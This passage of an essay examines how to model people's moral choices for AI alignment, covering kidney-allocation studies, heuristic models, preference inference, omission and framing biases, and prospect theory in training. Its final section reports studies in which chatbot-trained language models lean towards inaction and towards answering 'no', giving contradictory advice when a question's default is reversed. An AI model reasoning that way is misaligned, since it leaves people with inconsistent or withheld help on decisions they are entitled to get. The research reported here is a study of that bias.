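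Each participant made the choice twice and watched the shocks in between. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. One told the researchers, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before". A measure of response stability would count this as inconsistency, although the person was applying a principle to the two decisions together, much like the allocator who wanted a group to receive half of 100 kidneys. Repeated survey questions about imaginary patients avoid part of this problem because no patient has already lost out, but that also prevents them from detecting the principle.

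*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) tested prediction over a much longer period, with 301 participants who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier. In the new study, they decided whether a trolley would destroy the $1 bonuses of people on one track or another. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the earlier study were more likely to minimise lost bonuses. Those who had once failed to act when acting would have saved more people were also more likely to make the equivalent choice again, though few participants did so in the new study. Because each person stood to lose only $1, the result is better evidence about the persistence of moral habits than about behaviour under pressure.

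Based on these experiments, a designer can expect survey answers and real decisions to be somewhat related, but can't treat one as a measurement of the other. The real decision also isn't always the better guide to a person's values. A student with 20 seconds to act may respond to the distress of the moment, while someone reading about the choice at home has time to consider both sides but feels little of what is at stake.

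## Modelling the rules of thumb people use

A person may give the same answers every time without adding up weighted features. Many of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about the kidney task described rules that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. Some of these were heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore part of the information to make a decision easier. Cousins and colleagues have since built a model that can learn several such rules from a person's choices. It predicts real people's choices about as well as a weighted sum does, so comparing their accuracy does little to show which is closer to how people decide.

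### Thresholds, pruning and tallying

The interviewees imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules. After saying which features should count, they chose between patients in three pairs. The first pair was different for each person and presented a conflict between two features that the person had called relevant. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and Keswani and colleagues picked them because participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study had often changed their answers to them.

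Ten of the 20 participants applied a threshold to some feature or transformed it in another way that a constant weight can't represent. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations" whether one child or two might lose a parent. Four counted time on the waiting list only when it was between about 5 and 10 years. The interviewer had told everyone that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, and these four apparently used that figure to decide when a long wait becomes dangerous.

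Seven people dropped features on which the two patients hardly differed. The interviewee with the yes-or-no rule for dependents also dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as small, and chose the patient who would gain five more years of life. Dropping features can leave only one to compare, which is how several people reached the one-feature explanations described earlier.

Tallying means counting the features that favour each patient. One interviewee gave patient A three points, for dependents, years of life and a normal weight, and gave patient B two, for working hours and time on the list. The same person then said that dependents and years of life mattered more, so this was not a pure tally. Four interviewees used points of some kind.

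Four people changed their minds while giving their reasons. One of them had dismissed working hours, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six people said they were unsure about their judgements, and some of them wanted more information about the patients.

At the end of the interviews, the interviewer described five strategies, including following one's gut and choosing the option one would regret least. Most people said they came closest to giving each feature a priority weight and comparing the totals, and if-then rules came second. But they could say only which features weighed more, not how much more, and many confused their own strategy with the one they would recommend as a policy. A designer could therefore use the same interviews to support either a weighted sum or a set of rules.

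### Replacing weights with learned rules

Suppose an allocator gives a patient 0.8 points for having any dependents and nothing for additional ones. The straight line that best fits scores of 0, 0.8 and 0.8 for zero, one and two dependents rises by 0.4 per dependent, the weight used in earlier examples. This line undervalues the first dependent and overvalues the second. If each year of life is worth 0.1, the allocator would choose a patient with one dependent over a patient with none who would gain six more years, by 0.8 to 0.6. The line reverses that choice because it gives the dependent only 0.4. The allocator would also choose a patient with one dependent who would gain three more years over a patient with two dependents, because the second dependent adds nothing. The line reverses this choice too, because it adds 0.4 for the second dependent and only 0.3 for the extra years.

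Cousins and colleagues replace each weight with an "editing rule", which assigns points to every value of a feature. The rule can be a straight line, a step at a threshold, a curve that flattens out, or zero throughout for a feature the person ignores. In the second stage, the model combines the edited features into a probability of choosing patient A:

$$P(A) = \sigma\Big(\sum_F h_F(A_F) - \sum_F h_F(B_F)\Big)$$

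Here $h_F$ is the editing rule for feature F, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in points into a probability. If every editing rule is linear and σ is the logistic function, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model with points given by a weighted sum of the features. The rule for one feature can also depend on the value of another, called a context feature. The model can therefore represent the view of the two interviewees who thought that child dependents matter only when the children, or the patient, are young.

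The formula follows from a set of axioms about how the probabilities of different choices fit together:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Complementarity | The order in which the patients appear makes no difference, so the chances of choosing A and of choosing B add up to 1. |
| Weak transitivity | The chances of choosing A over B and B over C are enough to work out the chance of choosing A over C. |
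| Codomain span | For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival against whom the patient would win with that probability. |
| Noninteractive compositionality | The effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone. |
| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same holds for every feature that is not a context feature. |

The first three axioms give each patient a score. Adding the fourth splits that score into a separate curve for each feature, as in the formula above. Replacing the fourth with the fifth lets the curves depend on the context features.

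### How weak the assumptions are

Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as strictly weaker than the classical ones. They say that weak transitivity does not assume that preferences are transitive overall or come from "a single latent utility function". This is true of weak transitivity by itself. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70 percent of the time. These preferences form a cycle, yet they satisfy both weak transitivity and complementarity.

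The theorem in the same paper shows that the first three axioms are much stronger together. They imply that the chance of choosing A over B is $\sigma(h(A) - h(B))$, where h gives each patient one score. The person is more likely than not to choose the patient with the higher score, so h is a latent utility function and the circle is impossible. With a logistic σ, someone who chooses A over B and B over C 70 percent of the time must choose A over C 84 percent of the time.

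Much of this depends on codomain span, which Cousins and colleagues call a technical condition. It excludes the circle of three patients because only a few probabilities occur there. The condition can't be literally true of their first dataset, since four features with three values each describe only 81 patients. Without it, they prove only that a choice rule can depend on the difference between two numbers, one for each patient, which excludes almost nothing. If the patients' numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each difference identifies one pair of patients, and the rule can assign any probability to that pair.

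What the model does relax is the assumption that every feature has a constant weight. This is enough for thresholds but not for pruning, which depends on how far apart two patients are. One interviewee put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
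| B | 15 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 0 |

The rule selects A over B and B over C, because the years are close and the first patient in each pair has more dependents. It selects C over A because a ten-year difference is not close. Giving each patient a single score cannot reproduce all three choices. Pure tallying can also produce a cycle, for example when each of three patients ranks first on one feature, second on another and last on the remaining one.

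Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate their axioms, which they say describe the process a person would ideally follow. They leave open whether a system built on the axioms would match the process people use or an idealized version of it. If a person consistently ignores small differences, the system could match only the idealized version.

### The curves for one participant

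Cousins and colleagues fitted their model separately to each of 55 participants from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies. They allowed one context feature per person and assumed that a feature always pushes in the same direction. For example, extra years of life could not help a patient up to a point and then count against them.

The main example is P4, a participant in the first study. The patients in that study differed in dependents (0 to 2), decades of life gained (1 to 3), alcoholic drinks per day (0, 2 or 4) and past violent crimes (0 to 2). According to the fitted curves, dependents and drinking had the most influence on P4's choices and crimes had almost none. The first dependent counted for much more than the second. Extra decades of life mattered only for patients without dependents.

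Logistic regression, which fits the weighted sum, showed only how much each feature mattered overall. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, also showed the special role of the first dependent and the link between dependents and decades. The two-stage model correctly predicted 78 percent of the answers held back for testing, compared with 76 percent for logistic regression and 70 percent for the tree. An average participant in this study had about 115 test answers, so the two-point gap between the two-stage model and logistic regression amounts to two or three answers. The gap is also smaller than the variation of 4 to 5 points that Cousins and colleagues report for each of these two models.

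The curves are best read as a hypothesis about P4, because there were only three possible numbers of dependents. A large step followed by a small one could mean that P4 used a threshold, or that each additional dependent mattered somewhat less than the one before. Cousins and colleagues say that studies with real users still need to test whether people understand and trust such models.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

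The table gives average accuracy across participants for several of the models that Cousins and colleagues compared. The simulated deciders were five computer programs that followed heuristics taken from the interviews.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Generalized additive model | 87% | 84% | 88% |
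| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model did no better than logistic regression in the first study and one point better in the second. Another version, trained with a different measure of error, tied with logistic regression in both. The model's advantage over logistic regression is that it gives a more detailed description with about the same accuracy.

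The two-stage model had a clearer lead on the simulated deciders, but most of that lead came from fitting curves to the features. A generalized additive model, an older method that also adds up a curve for each feature, was only one point behind. The two-stage model beat both logistic regression and the neural network on every simulated decider except the pure tallier. That exception fits the earlier argument, because a tallier chooses by comparing the two patients feature by feature.

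The tie on real data could mean that most participants did something close to adding weights, or that adding weights and following a rule of thumb rarely give different answers on randomly drawn pairs. Suppose patients differ only in decades of life gained (1, 2 or 3) and dependents (0, 1 or 2). An allocator looks at decades first. If those are equal, the allocator favours a patient with any dependents over one with none, and flips a coin if both or neither have dependents. A weighted sum with 1.0 per decade and 0.4 per dependent gives the same answer for every pair of different patients except those with equal decades where one patient has one dependent and the other has two.

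Those exceptions make up one pair in twelve. In these pairs, the weighted sum always picks the patient with two dependents and is right half the time. A model that used the allocator's exact rule would also be right half the time, because nobody can predict a coin flip. Both models would therefore score 96 percent overall, although only the second describes what the allocator does.

### Evidence that could separate the models

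Researchers can tell candidate processes apart by choosing cases where they predict different choices. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* describes a study by Thoma and Williams in which people chose between two products but recognized only one. Quality ratings supported the recognized product in ten choices, the other product in ten and neither in ten. Someone who relies on recognition alone would pick the recognized product every time, while someone who counts both clues equally would guess when they conflict. In the kidney task, researchers could show the three patients from the pruning example two at a time. They could also repeat the pair in which one patient has one dependent and the other has two. An allocator who flips a coin should choose each patient about equally often, while one who values each dependent should more often choose the patient with two.

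Response times help distinguish processes that lead to the same choice. *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* starts from a method that assigns each person the strategy under which their choices are most probable. That method can't separate strategies that predict the same choices, so the paper adds decision times and confidence ratings. In the earlier example, a weighted sum favours A's 10 extra years of life over B's 2 extra dependents by only 1.0 to 0.8. Someone adding up points should therefore take a while, as in the drift-diffusion model, while someone who looks at years first and stops there should answer quickly.

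A third kind of evidence is what people say about their own reasoning. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how they had chosen. The weights people reported correlated with those in models fitted to their choices, with averages of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported which of three heuristics they had used, compared with 17 percent by chance.

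Other participants saw the same choices and were paid for accurate guesses, but they did worse than the people who had made the choices. The choosers therefore seem to have known something about their own reasoning that their choices did not reveal. The full weighted sum was the best-fitting model for only 40 percent of the choosers, so the researchers would have misjudged many people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone chose that way.

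People's accounts of how they make moral choices may be less accurate. Morris and colleagues note that people may not want to know about or admit their biases in social choices. Their check also depends on fitted models that didn't include interactions between attributes, so the models would have missed a rule like the one P4 seemed to use about decades of life.

Keswani, Cousins and several of their co-authors describe further methods in a 2026 paper, *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*. Researchers could hide the features and record which ones people uncover first, or track people's eye movements. They could also change a feature that someone claims to use and see whether that person's choice changes. Each method has weaknesses, so the paper recommends looking for conclusions that several methods support.

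### Whether a machine should copy the process

*Position* argues that many people care how an AI system reaches its choices, even if they are the choices a person would make, and especially when the stakes are high. In its survey of 150 people in the United States, 87 percent could imagine situations in which they would prefer an AI that reasons like a human to an equally accurate one that doesn't. Majorities chose the human-like system for 5 of 16 tasks, including advising on moral dilemmas and allocating scarce medical treatment.

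The survey's wording probably favoured the human-like system. It described that system as mirroring "a thoughtful, informed person" and the alternative as using reasoning that can feel "unfamiliar or foreign". It did not offer the option of a system whose reasoning was excellent but unusual.

Of the 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation, 13 thought AI could be useful for it, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One objected that AI systems "don't think like me". Three others, by contrast, hoped a system would be more objective than they were about features where they suspected their own bias. For example, a parent might worry about favouring other parents.

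Copying the process people use also makes explanations easier to check. A person can object to a curve that jumps at the first dependent, but few people could tell whether a weight of 0.4 is right. This benefit depends on the curve accurately describing how the system decides. The two-stage model guarantees that, but it doesn't guarantee that the curve describes how the person decides.

The practical case for modelling rules of thumb is strongest in new situations. The threshold and the straight line described earlier may fit choices about patients with up to two dependents almost equally well. For a patient with five, the line gives 2.0 points, equivalent to 20 extra years of life, while the threshold gives 0.8, equivalent to 8 years. A system that models the wrong process could pass every test on familiar cases and then badly misjudge unfamiliar ones. But a heuristic may not carry over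 to new situations either. *Position* concedes that models which capture human reasoning in one domain often fail in others.

Many heuristics exist because people find the full calculation difficult. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* discusses research in which some people, when choosing under time pressure, turned to simpler strategies, such as deciding by the most important attribute on which the options differ. A computer can add up eight features instantly, so it doesn't have this reason to ignore any of them. Ignoring features can also do harm, because several differences that each look negligible may together outweigh the one that decides the case. Machines have limits too, and Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems use heuristics. But the heuristics that suit a machine may differ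 from those that suit a person in a hurry.

For a kidney system, more than a quarter of the survey respondents considered it essential that the AI decide as they would "with sufficient time and information", and about another quarter considered this very desirable. More than half also wanted it to correct systematic errors that they would be prone to make themselves. A system that copied every shortcut people use would satisfy neither preference.

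Whether to copy a rule therefore depends on why the person follows it. The interviewee who refused to weigh two bereaved children against one was making a moral claim, and a system that replaced the threshold with a steady weight would misrepresent that claim. The people who ignored short waits were relying on a figure about survival on dialysis, which a system could replace with better medical data. The interviewee who dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time may simply have wanted an easier comparison. A fitted curve can't distinguish these reasons, because a step looks the same whatever caused it. *Position* suggests showing people the model of their choices and letting them edit its rules or mark reasoning they want it to avoid. When a person has ignored small differences to simplify a comparison, a designer could do the arithmetic for them, show them a pair in which those differences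 change the result, and ask whether they still want to ignore them.

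## Separating moral values from errors of judgement

A person's choices reflect both their values and their errors of judgement. Someone choosing between patients may pass one over because that patient seems to have a weaker claim, but also because they are reluctant to intervene or were influenced by the wording of the question. Random errors matter little because they tend to cancel out over many answers, but systematic errors remain, and a model fitted to those answers can't distinguish them from values.

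### One set of choices, two readings

Suppose a hospital's software assigns each kidney to a patient, and an allocator can either leave the assignment alone or give the kidney to someone else. In a series of similar cases the software picks patient A, and 80 percent of the time the allocator leaves the kidney with A instead of moving it to patient B. The log-odds of not acting are ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. This total has two parts:

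$$\ln\frac{P(\text{not act})}{P(\text{act})} = v + b$$

Here v is how much more the allocator values A getting the kidney than B getting it, and b is any tendency not to act that those values don't explain.

| Reading | v | b | What a system that follows v does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The allocator favours A and has no bias | 1.39 | 0 | Leaves the kidney with A |
| The allocator favours B but is reluctant to intervene | −0.50 | 1.89 | Moves the kidney to B |

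Both readings predict 80 percent, so thousands more choices of the same kind would not help decide between them. Yet a system that follows the inferred value acts in opposite ways under the two readings. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model does not avoid the problem, because the model treats all error as symmetrical noise. This amounts to setting b to zero and counting the whole 1.39 as value.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

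Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores the possible actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer who knows what the person would do in every situation must find a pair that produces this behaviour. Such a pair exists for any reward function, because one possible planner outputs the behaviour regardless of the scores.

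Scientists faced with many theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the pair, and three absurd pairs turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do, mistakes included.
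- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and fails every time.

Each pair needs only a few lines beyond a description of the behaviour, and no pair can be much shorter than that description. A realistic account has to include more, such as how strongly each bias acts and when. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will then pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include that difference.

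Every realistic account also has a counterpart of almost the same length, in which all the values are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of the values it is given. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an allocator who tries to help the neediest patients and usually succeeds from one who tries to harm them and usually fails. Without further assumptions, whatever a system does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half of the largest possible loss.

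One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could express the realistic account in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their result to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take short programs. Only someone who already knew the right account would have a reason to choose the contrived language. A critic could also object that the greater complexity of realistic accounts is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments, but the result about reversed twins does not depend on it.

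People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observing behaviour. These are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. To make similar judgements, an AI system would need some of these assumptions too, and a few simple ones might be enough.

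### Assumptions that psychology can supply

Psychologists often reword a question so that a suspected bias pushes the other way. In the kidney example, the software could assign the kidney to B, so that not acting now favours B. An allocator who favours A by 1.39 and has no bias would still give A the kidney 80 percent of the time. An allocator who favours B by 0.5 and is reluctant to intervene would do so only 8 percent of the time, because the log-odds of A getting it are now −0.5 − 1.89 = −2.39. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the log-odds of A getting the kidney when the software picks A and when it picks B, then

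$$v = \frac{L_A + L_B}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{L_A - L_B}{2}$$

This calculation assumes that the allocator's values are the same in both versions and that the bias is equally strong in both directions. It also assumes that people pursue their values, at least in the modest sense that they get what they value more often than not. The reluctant allocator gives the kidney to B, the preferred patient, in 20 percent of cases when the software picks A and 92 percent when it picks B, or 56 percent overall. The reversed twin prefers A and succeeds only 44 percent of the time, so the assumption excludes it. Applied to each kind of case separately, however, the same assumption would also exclude the reluctant allocator and any other allocator whose bias is strong enough to reverse a choice.

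Researchers can also show people their conflicting answers and ask which they endorse after reflection, a small step towards reflective equilibrium. An allocator might say "I hadn't noticed that I was just following the software" or "I don't think I should take a kidney away from someone". This method assumes that reflection removes errors without adding new ones. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it always does. They cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. In other experiments they cite, the order of questions changed how people described their values. Giving participants the arguments in different orders would show how much the procedure affects what they endorse.

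A third approach is to model the error explicitly. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). In the standard footbridge dilemma, a person can push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. Refusing could reflect either a norm against killing or a general preference for inaction. In a modified version, the man is already falling and would stop the trolley, but the person could save him by grabbing his arm. The norm now favours acting, while inaction saves more lives.

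The model assumes that a person follows the consequences with probability C. Otherwise the person follows the norm with probability N, and if neither decides the matter, declines to act with probability I. With invented values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the model predicts these answers:

| What the norm favours | Effect of acting on overall welfare | Share who act |
|---|---|---|
| Not acting | Better | 47% |
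| Not acting | Worse | 17% |
| Acting | Better | 75% |
| Acting | Worse | 45% |

A researcher could work out C, N and I from the percentages alone. Better consequences raise the share who act by 30 points, so C is 0.3. Among the other 70 percent, the norm makes a difference of 28 points, so N is 28/70, or 0.4. Of the remaining 42 percent, 17 act and 25 don't, so I is 25/42, or about 0.6.

The four versions determine three numbers only because the model fixes how those numbers combine. The model also treats the preference for inaction as something other than a moral norm. Someone who thinks the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue would act less often in the arm-grabbing case, and the model would attribute part of that moral view to the preference for inaction, I.

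### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. This tendency is called omission bias, a name that implies it is an error. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated a 1991 experiment with 313 Americans. In one of its stories, John is about to play a tennis final against Ivan, a professional who is allergic to cayenne pepper. John knows that the club's salad dressing contains it, and he hopes Ivan will fall ill. In one version John recommends the dressing, while in another Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing.

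Each participant read only one version of a story, so nobody could adjust their answer by comparing the two. Participants judged harmful actions more immoral than harmful omissions by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. A random person who read about an action would therefore give a harsher rating than one who read about an omission about 63 percent of the time. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions (2022)*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found a similar average difference of 0.45, although with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. The difference was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions.

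Those who consider the difference an error point out that the victim suffers equally whether the harm comes through action or inaction. They have a strong case when the same person bears both risks. Some parents refuse a vaccine even though the disease is more likely to kill their child than the vaccine is. The cause of death makes no difference to the child's interests, so a parent who accepts the larger risk to avoid acting seems to be making a mistake at the child's expense. However, Jamison and colleagues report criticisms that the vaccination studies used questions too complicated to isolate a preference for omission, and that some participants might refuse on principle to consider any risk of death.

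Many philosophers defend a distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which matters most when acting would shift harm from one person to another. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* reports that participants thought it permissible to let a trolley kill five people when diverting it would kill one, but not to divert a trolley from one person towards five. Five people die in both cases, but the agent allows the deaths in the first and causes them in the second. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* argues that such judgements express a different set of values rather than a failure of reasoning, and that psychologists have no authority to decide which set is better.

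Jamison and colleagues also found that participants saw actions as more intentional and more closely connected to the outcome than omissions. This finding fits either view. Participants might be misjudging John's intentions, which the story makes equally bad in both versions, or they might reasonably think that someone who recommends the dressing is more determined to do harm than someone who keeps quiet.

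The pattern is also not a general preference for passivity. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* reports three experiments in which people chose between a selfish and a fair division of money, with one option already ticked. They were no more likely to take the selfish option when it was already ticked than when they had to select it themselves.

Reversing the software's assignment can measure an allocator's reluctance to intervene, but can't show whether that reluctance is an error. An allocator who believes that taking a kidney from its intended recipient wrongs that patient would give the same answers as one who just dislikes intervening. To separate the two, researchers could vary whether the patient knows about the assignment. The reluctance should be stronger when the patient expects the kidney if it comes from the moral belief, but should stay the same if it comes from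 a dislike of intervening.

### Wording and the number of lives

Framing effects are changes in judgement caused by describing the same options differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Seventy-two percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600, but only 22 percent chose the certain option when it was described as 400 people dying.

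The log-odds of choosing certainty are 0.94 under the first wording and −1.27 under the second. If the wordings distort people's values equally in opposite directions, the formula for reversed questions gives a slight preference for the gamble, −0.16, and a framing effect of 1.11. But if only the second wording distorts them, the underlying preference is 0.94 in favour of certainty. Averaging over wordings therefore gives a definite answer only because the researcher has assumed where the neutral point is.

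Framing is easier to call an error than omission bias, since few people would defend basing a life-or-death choice on the word "saved". The main objection to calling it an error is that participants may not read the two descriptions as equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and found that the effect disappeared when the numbers were explicitly exact. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson found a clear effect with exact numbers. The average effect in moral judgement is also smaller than the famous example suggests. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants and found a difference of 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after they corrected for publication bias towards positive results.

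The type of question can affect moral judgements as much as its wording does. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found that people relied on a treatment's effectiveness in a matching task, where they had to make two treatments equal, but paid more attention to patients' suffering when they chose between treatments or rated them. None of these formats is obviously neutral. A matching task may make people neglect suffering because suffering is hard to quantify, or it may correct a tendency to neglect effectiveness.

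People can also be insensitive to the number of lives at stake. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Someone who cared only about lives saved would have given the same number both times. The participants seem to have cared partly about the proportion saved, although if they had cared only about that, their second answer would have been 174,000.

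Many researchers regard this as an error, because a life is no less valuable when more people are in danger. A participant might reply that a treatment is better if it helps a larger share of patients, but the question already fixed how many people it would save. In 1977, the philosopher John Taurek offered a more radical defence of ignoring numbers. He argued that when a drug can save either one person or five others, it is permissible to flip a coin, because no individual suffers the combined loss of the five. His argument doesn't explain the grant answers either, because it gives no reason to demand more rescues when more people are at risk.

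Diminishing concern for each additional life is harder to classify. The formula that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to wartime dilemmas used square roots, so saving four times as many people counted for only twice as much. Suppose a system must choose between saving 30 people for certain and a 50 percent chance of saving 100. Square-root values favour the certain option, 5.5 to 5.0. If the square root reflects difficulty imagining large numbers and each life should count equally, the gamble is better, 50 to 30. People may also have a considered objection to gambling with lives, so asking them about certain outcomes as well as risky ones would help separate this caution from insensitivity to large numbers.

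### Prospect theory as a training objective

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, a descriptive model of how people choose under risk, brings several of these patterns together. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which a change of wording can move. Each additional unit matters less than the one before, and losses count for more than equal gains. Their 1992 estimates, from gambles for money, give:

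$$v(x) = x^{0.88} \ \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(x) = -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} \ \text{ for losses}$$

Suppose someone applied this formula to years of life, and a kidney would give A 10 more years and B 20. If the software has assigned the kidney to A, moving it to B produces a gain of 14.0 and a loss of 17.1. If the software has assigned it to B, moving it to A produces a gain of 7.6 and a loss of 31.4. The loss is larger than the gain in both cases, so applying the formula would leave the kidney with whichever patient the software chose, although nothing about the patients has changed.

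In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted prospect theory to the training of language models in *KTO*, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Common methods at the time learned from pairs of replies in which a person had marked the better one. KTO needs only single replies with a label of desirable or undesirable. For each reply it computes r, the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to give that reply than it was before this training. It compares r with a reference point $z_0$, which measures how far the model has moved on average. The reply's value is then

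$$\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) \ \text{ if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) \ \text{ if undesirable}$$

Training adjusts the model to raise the average value. The S-shaped function σ flattens out at both ends, so training soon stops changing the probability of a reply that is already much more or less likely than the reference point, and β controls how soon. The λs set how much each kind of label counts. They are equal by default, so a designer who wants loss aversion has to make them unequal. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or outperformed methods based on pairs of replies for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

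The gains and losses in KTO concern the probability of replies, not the welfare of patients, so the method does not by itself make a model loss-averse in decisions about kidneys. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledged that a function derived from gambles for money almost certainly doesn't match how people value text. KTO's success shows that the function's shape is useful for training, but it doesn't make prospect theory a moral standard.

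A designer could use prospect theory as an error model, estimating how framing and loss aversion affected the people who labelled the replies and then removing those effects. The designer could instead use it as an objective, rewarding whatever people perceive as valuable, including the distortions. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, warn that directly imitating human judgements risks reproducing the limits of human thinking, and prefer systems whose moral reasoning expands with their capacity.

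Designers have good reason not to copy the effect of a word such as "saved" on people's judgements, but loss aversion needs more care. A patient who already expects a kidney may have a claim to it that another patient lacks, and an objective that removed all loss aversion would remove that claim too. A designer could list the expectation as a feature and give it a weight, so that the claim depends on what someone promised the patient and not on which option the software happened to select.

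### Amplified biases in language models

Language models can acquire biases of this kind without anyone choosing them as an objective. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in four studies. The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, and found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, replicated this result and also found a bias towards answering "no" in most models. Their advice could therefore reverse when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it.

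Both biases reappeared in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. The models also chose an altruistic option about half the time when it required action but 99 percent of the time when it required none. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

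The fourth study looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of one model, Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The version trained as a chatbot had both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably came from the stage at which developers reward replies that people consider good. People who rate single replies may prefer a cautious "no" each time without seeing that two such answers contradict each other. The comparison covers only one family of models, and other developers' training may work differently.

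*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, some of them newer, on 218 dilemmas with reversed defaults. In one dilemma, a friend can put an injured deer out of its misery. The friend waits for the model's instruction in the first version, and will go ahead unless the model objects in the second. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Such answers made up 55 percent of the total for Gemma 3 12B, 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 percent for Grok 4.3. These rates overstate how common the pattern is generally, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Across their eight main models, the average was 30 percent on these dilemmas and 17 percent on a random sample from the full pool. They did not test people, so the figures can't show whether newer models are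 still more biased than humans.

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts meant to reduce the bias. The table gives averages for the eight main models.

| Prompt | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Reason step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
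| Answer, imagine the reversed default, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Reflection improved results when it came before the answer but worsened them when it came after. Lee and colleagues suggest that models which answer first then rationalise their initial preference for inaction. Part of the improvement from the two helpful prompts was misleading, because some models switched to favouring action in both versions. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

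The test cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because inaction always corresponds to "no". *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* has a similar problem. It asked two models whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o said yes 41.5 percent of the time and o1-mini, a reasoning model, 99.2 percent. Since "yes" always meant acting, the difference could reflect the models' values, their readiness to act or a preference for the word "yes". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to format changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

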